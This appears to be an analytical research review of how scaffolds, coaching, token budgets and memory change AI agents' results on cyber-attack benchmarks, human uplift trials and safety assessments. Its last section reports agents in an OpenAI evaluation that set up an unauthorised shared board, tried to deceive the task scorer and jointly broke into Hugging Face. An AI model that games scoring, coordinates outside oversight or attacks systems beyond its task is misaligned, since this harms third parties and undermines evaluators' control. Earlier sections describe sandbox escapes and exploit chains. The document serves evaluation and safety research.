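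An unchanged agent also solves different tasks from one run to the next, so a new scaffold can look better or worse by luck. To measure this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

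No scaffold was consistently best. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two scaffolds with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

In other programming tests, changing the scaffold affected token use more than success rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and half as many in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 points in success rates and a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. An attacker with a fixed budget could use the saved tokens for extra attempts.

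These results may understate what a scaffold can do in a long attack. *Harness or Model?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the scaffold shortened older tool results as the context filled up. Shortening them had a large effect when the context window was small and almost none when it was large.

### Coaching on ExploitBench

The *ExploitBench* researchers compared scaffolds on attack tasks. They ran all nine models again with coaching, in which the scaffold reminded the model to submit what it had, to consolidate its progress towards the end of the run, and to continue if it stopped early. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which at least one of three runs reached each stage, without and then with coaching:

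| Model | Control inside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 0 → 0 | $51 → $67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 0 | $30 → $46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | $5 → $7 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 18 → 16 | $204 → $299 |

Without coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more bugs than any other public model. GPT-5.5 took the lead when the models were coached, gaining control on nearly twice as many bugs as any other public model.

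Gemini's drop with coaching is hard to interpret. About three times as many of its runs ended early because the connection to the model failed, and it even reached the faulty code on fewer bugs (29 instead of 40). The paper presents the drop as evidence that coaching can harm a model, but the failed connections could account for much of it. Repeating the coached runs with a stable connection would help show how much of the drop coaching caused.

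GPT-5.5's gain may come partly from using more compute. Both conditions had a limit of 300 turns, but the coached runs cost 30% more, probably because the model kept working when it would otherwise have stopped.

Even so, extra attempts would probably not have produced the same gain. Without coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox in 31 runs, spread over 13 bugs. With three runs per bug, it can have succeeded only once on at most four of them, since

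4 × 1 + 9 × 3 = 31.

If many other bugs had been barely within its reach, it should have succeeded only once on more of the 13. Three more attempts per bug would therefore probably add a few bugs, but not nine.

The gain didn't carry over to the later stages. With coaching, GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on one bug instead of two and no longer redirected the program on any. Mythos Preview cost almost one and a half times as much with coaching. It got outside on 27 bugs instead of 21 but ran its own code on two fewer, and a difference of two bugs could easily be chance.

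### OpenAI's own tool and the gap between models

The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. It gained control inside the sandbox on 20 bugs, about as many as with coaching, and ran its own code on one. No other public model ran its own code in any condition. GPT-5.5 did so in a single run, on a bug where it had already shown every other capability in the simple loop. Either Codex helped it finish a nearly complete chain, or it was lucky on the last step.

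The difference in cost was much clearer. A run in Codex cost about $10, compared with $51 in the simple loop, partly because Codex let the model stop earlier. Three runs in the simple loop cost as much as about 15 in Codex, but the benchmark allowed three in each. A comparison with equal spending would probably have favoured Codex more strongly.

The paper's conclusion that the model matters far more than the scaffold is right for complete exploits but too strong for the steps before them. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs in the simple loop, while Codex raised GPT-5.5's count from zero to one. At the middle stage, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 22 bugs, and coaching GPT-5.5 cut that lead by nine.

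The paper also concludes that context management is not the bottleneck for models with large context windows, although it can save time and money. But no condition changed context management alone. Codex has it and the simple loop does not, but they also differ in prompts, tool handling and stopping behaviour. The paper itself credits Codex's prompts and context management with improving GPT-5.5's results, so it is safer to conclude only that a model can make considerable progress on a single exploit without context management.

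The paper also argues that more turns wouldn't have got the public models past the sandbox, because each new capability takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. Mythos Preview's successful runs don't show such steep growth. It typically gained its first capabilities within 40 turns, could read and change data inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. A moderately higher limit might therefore have mattered for runs that were still making progress, as it did in OpenAI's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

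### Five ways to improve an agent for under $36

Wei and colleagues, in their Princeton-led study of 2025, compared several uses of the same small budget. They assumed an attacker with no outside help who could improve an agent in five ways:

- make more attempts at each task;
- allow more rounds within an attempt;
- have the model revise its instructions after a failure;
- train the model further on its own successful runs;
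- have the model redesign the agent's workflow.

The main comparison used 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The original agent solved a task in 58% of single attempts, each limited to 20 rounds. The best method revised the instructions after each failure. With eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, which cost less than $36, it achieved a relative improvement of more than 40%, which implies a new score of at least 0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81.

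Part of the gain comes from the measure. The baseline is the success rate of one attempt, while the improved score could count a success in any of several. If the agent had a 58% chance on every task, a second attempt alone would raise the score to

1 − 0.42² ≈ 0.82.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than this. A claim about scaffolds depends on whether the agent got better or just had more chances, though the distinction matters little to an attacker who can reset the target.

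Wei and colleagues increased the attempts from 1 to 10 and the rounds from 10 to 30, and both had diminishing returns. In longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating one command, and the context window became a limit when the scaffold didn't remove old text. Further training made the agent's attempts more alike. The version with the most training did better on the first attempt at the practice tasks but gained less from later attempts.

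An attacker who can't reset the target gets only one attempt, so they can't try again with the same or revised instructions. They can still allow more rounds within that attempt, and they can train the model or redesign the workflow beforehand. But training and redesign require practice tasks and repeated testing, which quickly use up a small budget. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the risk separately for attackers who can reset the target and those who can't.

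The exact percentage is of little use for current systems. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open model from 2024. A model that already solves 90% of these tasks on its first attempt couldn't improve by 40%. On harder tasks, newer models may gain more from a larger budget than this one did.

### One long run or several short ones

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports experiments by AISI and Irregular with models released before and during November 2025. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's experiments, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

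The agents needed a scaffold that compacted their context in order to run that long. The experiments therefore don't show what the additional tokens would have achieved without that scaffold, and AISI acknowledges that it can't say precisely how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. Older models gained less from the same type of scaffold, so at least part of the ability to use a large budget comes from the model.

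McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared using a fixed budget for one long run with dividing it among several short ones. Several short runs helped most on medical and academic questions that the model answered without tools, and least on tasks such as programming, where the environment kept the results of the agent's actions. McFadyen and colleagues call these tasks "stateful", but each attempt could start from a fresh copy of the environment, unlike attempts on the stateful targets in Wei and colleagues' study.

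The controlled part of that study included no attacks. But exploit chains have the relevant property, because an agent that restarts must regain its first foothold before it can try anything new. For long chains, the strongest alternative to a new scaffold is therefore probably a longer run rather than more attempts.

A longer run also produces more text than the context window can hold, so extra budget and extra memory may each help little without the other. An experiment could check this by testing a small and a large budget, each with and without the memory. If memory mainly makes long runs usable, it should help much more with the large budget. A test at only one fairly small budget could miss this benefit entirely.

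Running out of budget doesn't prove that a larger one would have helped. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed tasks on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. A much larger limit hardly improved its success rate, so the model was apparently making little progress when those runs ended.

Testers can find out where a larger budget stops helping without running the agent separately at each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs and counts how many would have succeeded under lower limits. This assumes that an agent wouldn't behave differently if it knew about the lower limit. By this method, larger budgets raised success on Cybench but didn't meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive investigation.

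Some methods combine a new attempt with memory of the last one. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents that had failed a task received a summary of the failed run and specific feedback, then tried again. Their success rate on these tasks rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. A second attempt without the summary or feedback would probably have solved some of the tasks, so this increase is an upper limit on what memory and feedback contributed together.

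### What a safety assessment covers

A safety assessment that finds an agent unable to complete an attack has tested one combination of model, scaffold and budget. Changing only the model or only the scaffold can reverse the result, as it did in the CheckMate study. The budget affects trends as well as single results. AISI estimates that the measured growth in cyber time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

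The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks the companies that sign it to assess risks throughout a model's life, including after release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these companies have to test models with state-of-the-art methods that match what malicious users could do, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and compute.

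*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) examined the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three account for better scaffolds in some way, but they mostly schedule new assessments around changes to the model, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in effective compute. A developer could therefore add memory and a planner between assessments without triggering a new one. OpenAI's framework is a partial exception because it also covers agent systems that substantially advance the frontier.

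Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that auditors should track whether the scaffold has changed, especially if the agent can rewrite it. They haven't shown that such changes make new tasks possible. They propose an experiment that would keep one model fixed and add abilities to its scaffold one at a time, such as running tests, searching code, and writing and saving tools for later. After each addition, they would measure the share of tasks solved at least once, allowing the same number of attempts each time.

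That measure would also show which scaffold changes need a new assessment. If a scaffold only helps an agent solve the same tasks sooner, an earlier test with many attempts and a large budget would have found those abilities. Bouchari and colleagues' planner probably did only this, since the agent solved 19 tasks at least once with or without it. A new assessment is needed when a scaffold lets the agent solve tasks that it could not have solved with the old one in any practical number of attempts. Greater reliability can still increase the danger when an attacker has only one attempt.

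### The price of testing again

Retesting after every update would be expensive. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. McFadyen and colleagues' set of 71 cyber tasks, with five runs each, would cost

71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550

at that price. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day. Testing two a day would cost about $2.6 million a year for one model in one scaffold, not counting the people who read the transcripts. More expensive models would raise the bill considerably: the 123 uncoached runs of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost about $25,000.

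Frequent tests also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 updates with no real effect would still appear to change the score. Two tests a day would then produce a false alarm about every ten days. Many updates make no difference. Liu and Han cite another study in which 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant improvement but nearly doubled token use.

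Retesting makes most sense after changes that could plausibly affect long attacks, such as a new memory system, a new planner, new tools or the ability to continue after the context window fills. Evaluators could first run a small set of tasks and repeat the full assessment only if the results changed. The small set would have to include long chains, because a new memory system may not change the scores on single exploits. Minor updates could also add up to a large change, so an occasional full assessment would still be necessary.

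None of this covers scaffolds that the developer doesn't control. Outside researchers built PentestGPT v2 around commercial models, and a developer may learn of such a system only after its release. To allow for this, a developer can add a safety margin by treating a model as somewhat more capable than its test results indicate. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that evaluation methods aren't yet good enough to set the size of that margin with confidence.

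## Human trials and cases outside benchmarks

When someone attacks a system with a chatbot's help, they run the commands, keep the notes and decide what to try after a failure, which are tasks that a scaffold handles for an agent. Trials with people therefore measure something different from agent benchmarks. Case studies and real incidents also differ from benchmarks because they involve systems that nobody built as a test.

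### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants attempt three attack chains, with tasks in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

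On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. The estimates for each skill level were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point rise would be important if it were real, but the trial was too small to detect it reliably. The trial would have needed about 114 novices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48% at the 5% significance level, and about 73 per group for a rise from 10% to 28%. It had about 78 people per group, and only some were novices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required number from 114 to about 194 novices per group.

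Results on the harder chains are even less informative about uplift. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, a trial can't show whether the AI didn't help or helped with several steps but not enough to finish the chain.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. More novices may then reach the later steps without being any better at linking them. Comparing only the people who reached a later step wouldn't show whether AI improved linking, because AI may have helped weaker participants get that far. The speed results have the same problem because they leave out everyone who failed. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but the differences were not significant.

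The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards on, while many agent evaluations try to measure what a model can do without them.

### Why human uplift does not measure scaffold uplift

The control group in the RAND trial had no model, whereas a test of scaffold uplift uses the same model in both conditions. People in both groups could remember a password and change their plans, so the difference between the groups measures what a model adds for people who can already remember and replan. That difference could be close to zero even for a model that would gain a great deal from a better scaffold.

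*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Sperisen and colleagues later ran Claude Code for less than $20 in total, so RAND now has all three kinds of results on the same challenges. Running GPT-5 as an agent on the harder chains would help separate the effect of using an agent from the effect of using newer models. If it succeeded where people with GPT-5 had failed, newer models couldn't explain its success.

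The rerun also had an unplanned form of memory. One model found the progress that a different model had left on the target and used it to save time and money. Some of the reported times and costs may therefore be lower than those of an attack from a clean start.

A hacking competition allows a closer comparison. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. They also ran three models in four scaffolds on the same challenges. The table gives the number solved:

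| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The choice of scaffold made a difference of nine challenges with Sonnet 4.5 and two with Haiku 3.5. Haiku often reread the task and started again, discarding its earlier progress, and none of the four scaffolds got it past three challenges.

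Spending doesn't explain the whole gap. Based on the average costs Tang and colleagues report, the NYU agent with Sonnet 4.5 cost about $97 to run and the proprietary agent about $96, yet the proprietary agent solved five more challenges. Claude Code solved 11 for about $57. The scaffolds differed in planning and tools, and the NYU agent couldn't maintain an interactive web session, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of memory or replanning separately.

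The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 would have come second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that people often limited the AI by giving it poor prompts and too little context. The agents' results fit that explanation, but the contest had no randomised group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI improved people's performance.

The proprietary agent's developers then guided it by hand on the five tasks it had failed, and it solved two of them. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to repair its working environment, and a person did the replanning by redirecting it to the actual problem. The person also supplied a file that the agent couldn't download, and nobody reran the agent without guidance, so there is no way to tell how much the redirection contributed.

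### Five linked steps in a working cloud system

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search by staff for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live version but no real data. The assumed attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access. Unlike the designers of a cyber range, who build in a route to the target, the staff did not know whether one existed.

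The staff used three set-ups. In the first, a commercial coding agent reviewed the source code. In the second, an agent that the staff built with Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, worked autonomously in the staging system. In the third, a security researcher directed a commercial coding agent and approved each action.

The autonomous agent and the human-directed one found the same previously unknown misconfiguration. Exploiting it took five independent steps and gave an ordinary user access to other people's work. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

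One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI doesn't specify which set-up produced that figure, so a person may have helped choose the steps. It also gives no details of the autonomous agent's memory or planner, and no version of the agent ran without them for comparison.

A single success shows that a current model can take part in finding and linking five steps on a real system, but not how reliably it does so. The same result could have come from an agent that completes such a chain in 77% of its runs or one that completes it in 8%. AISI doesn't report the number of attempts.

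The £150 is also the cost of a success and may exclude earlier failures. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so the discovery was cheap even with every failed run included, though this doesn't count staff time. Source-code review was the easiest set-up to start, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to check many exaggerated reports.

AISI compared several models without naming them or publishing scores. All of them found something worth fixing, and the most capable ones linked several flaws together. We would expect this if chaining were harder than finding single flaws. But the models may have had different set-ups or budgets, and the case study doesn't report which ones failed to build a chain, or at what point.

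The staging system's defences make this case more realistic than a range where triggering an alarm has no consequences. The more advanced monitoring flagged some of the aggressive activity as anomalous, so defenders might have stopped a real attacker partway.

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a related project in which teams from nine organisations spent a month scanning public code and made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. It makes a stronger claim about scaffolds, concluding that they mattered more than the choice of model. However, each team built its own tools, and the project had no controlled comparison between scaffolds. Most of the work was also finding and checking possible flaws in code, so the conclusion may hold for that task without applying to complete exploits, where the model made the larger difference on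 ExploitBench.

### Shared notes among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research, counts more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days.

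Each agent was supposed to work on its own ExploitGym task. Many of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they began looking for a way to deceive the scoring system. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The board served several of the functions that memory serves in a scaffold. One agent had little budget left when a new agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on a file of findings and current projects, and the new agent used it to decide that it didn't need to repeat an earlier inspection. The notes also survived technical resets that returned individual agents to an earlier state.

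The board also had the usual problems of a large store. Its main list became so long that agents created separate mailboxes to make messages easier to find. Some agents overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing messages to prove who had written them. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

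METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and left the results for the others. An agent working alone would gain nothing from an experiment that ended its run.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much sharing could matter for a chain. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of making each one. If the agents work separately, a single agent has to make all three, and the chance that any of them does is about

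700 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.00009.

If they share every discovery and can use one another's results, each discovery needs only one successful agent. The chance is then

(1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.91.

With only ten agents, the chance would still be about 0.0001 even with sharing. The effect in this example is large only when many agents share notes, as they did in the incident.

No comparable group of agents ran with the same computing budget but without the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, many of which ran for days. Agents also used the board to assign work, exchange tools and pass on access, so even a fair comparison with and without it would measure the effects of cooperation as well as memory. Some of the agents' progress would have remained without any notes because it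 was in the systems they had already compromised.

Comparing agents that used the board with those that didn't would be misleading too, because agents that were stuck on a task were more likely to find the board. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had solved. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI suspects that training models to work in teams had taught them to look for ways to communicate, so another model might have used the board much less.

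An experiment on an isolated range could separate these effects by comparing groups of agents that have no notes, private notes or a shared board, with the same number of agents and total budget in each group. The gain from private notes would measure the effect of memory, and any further gain from the shared board would measure the effect of cooperation.

METR notes that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without more experiments, or how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them. In the period METR studied, the agents never found the general method of deceiving the scorer that they were looking for. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warn that the model's summaries may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.
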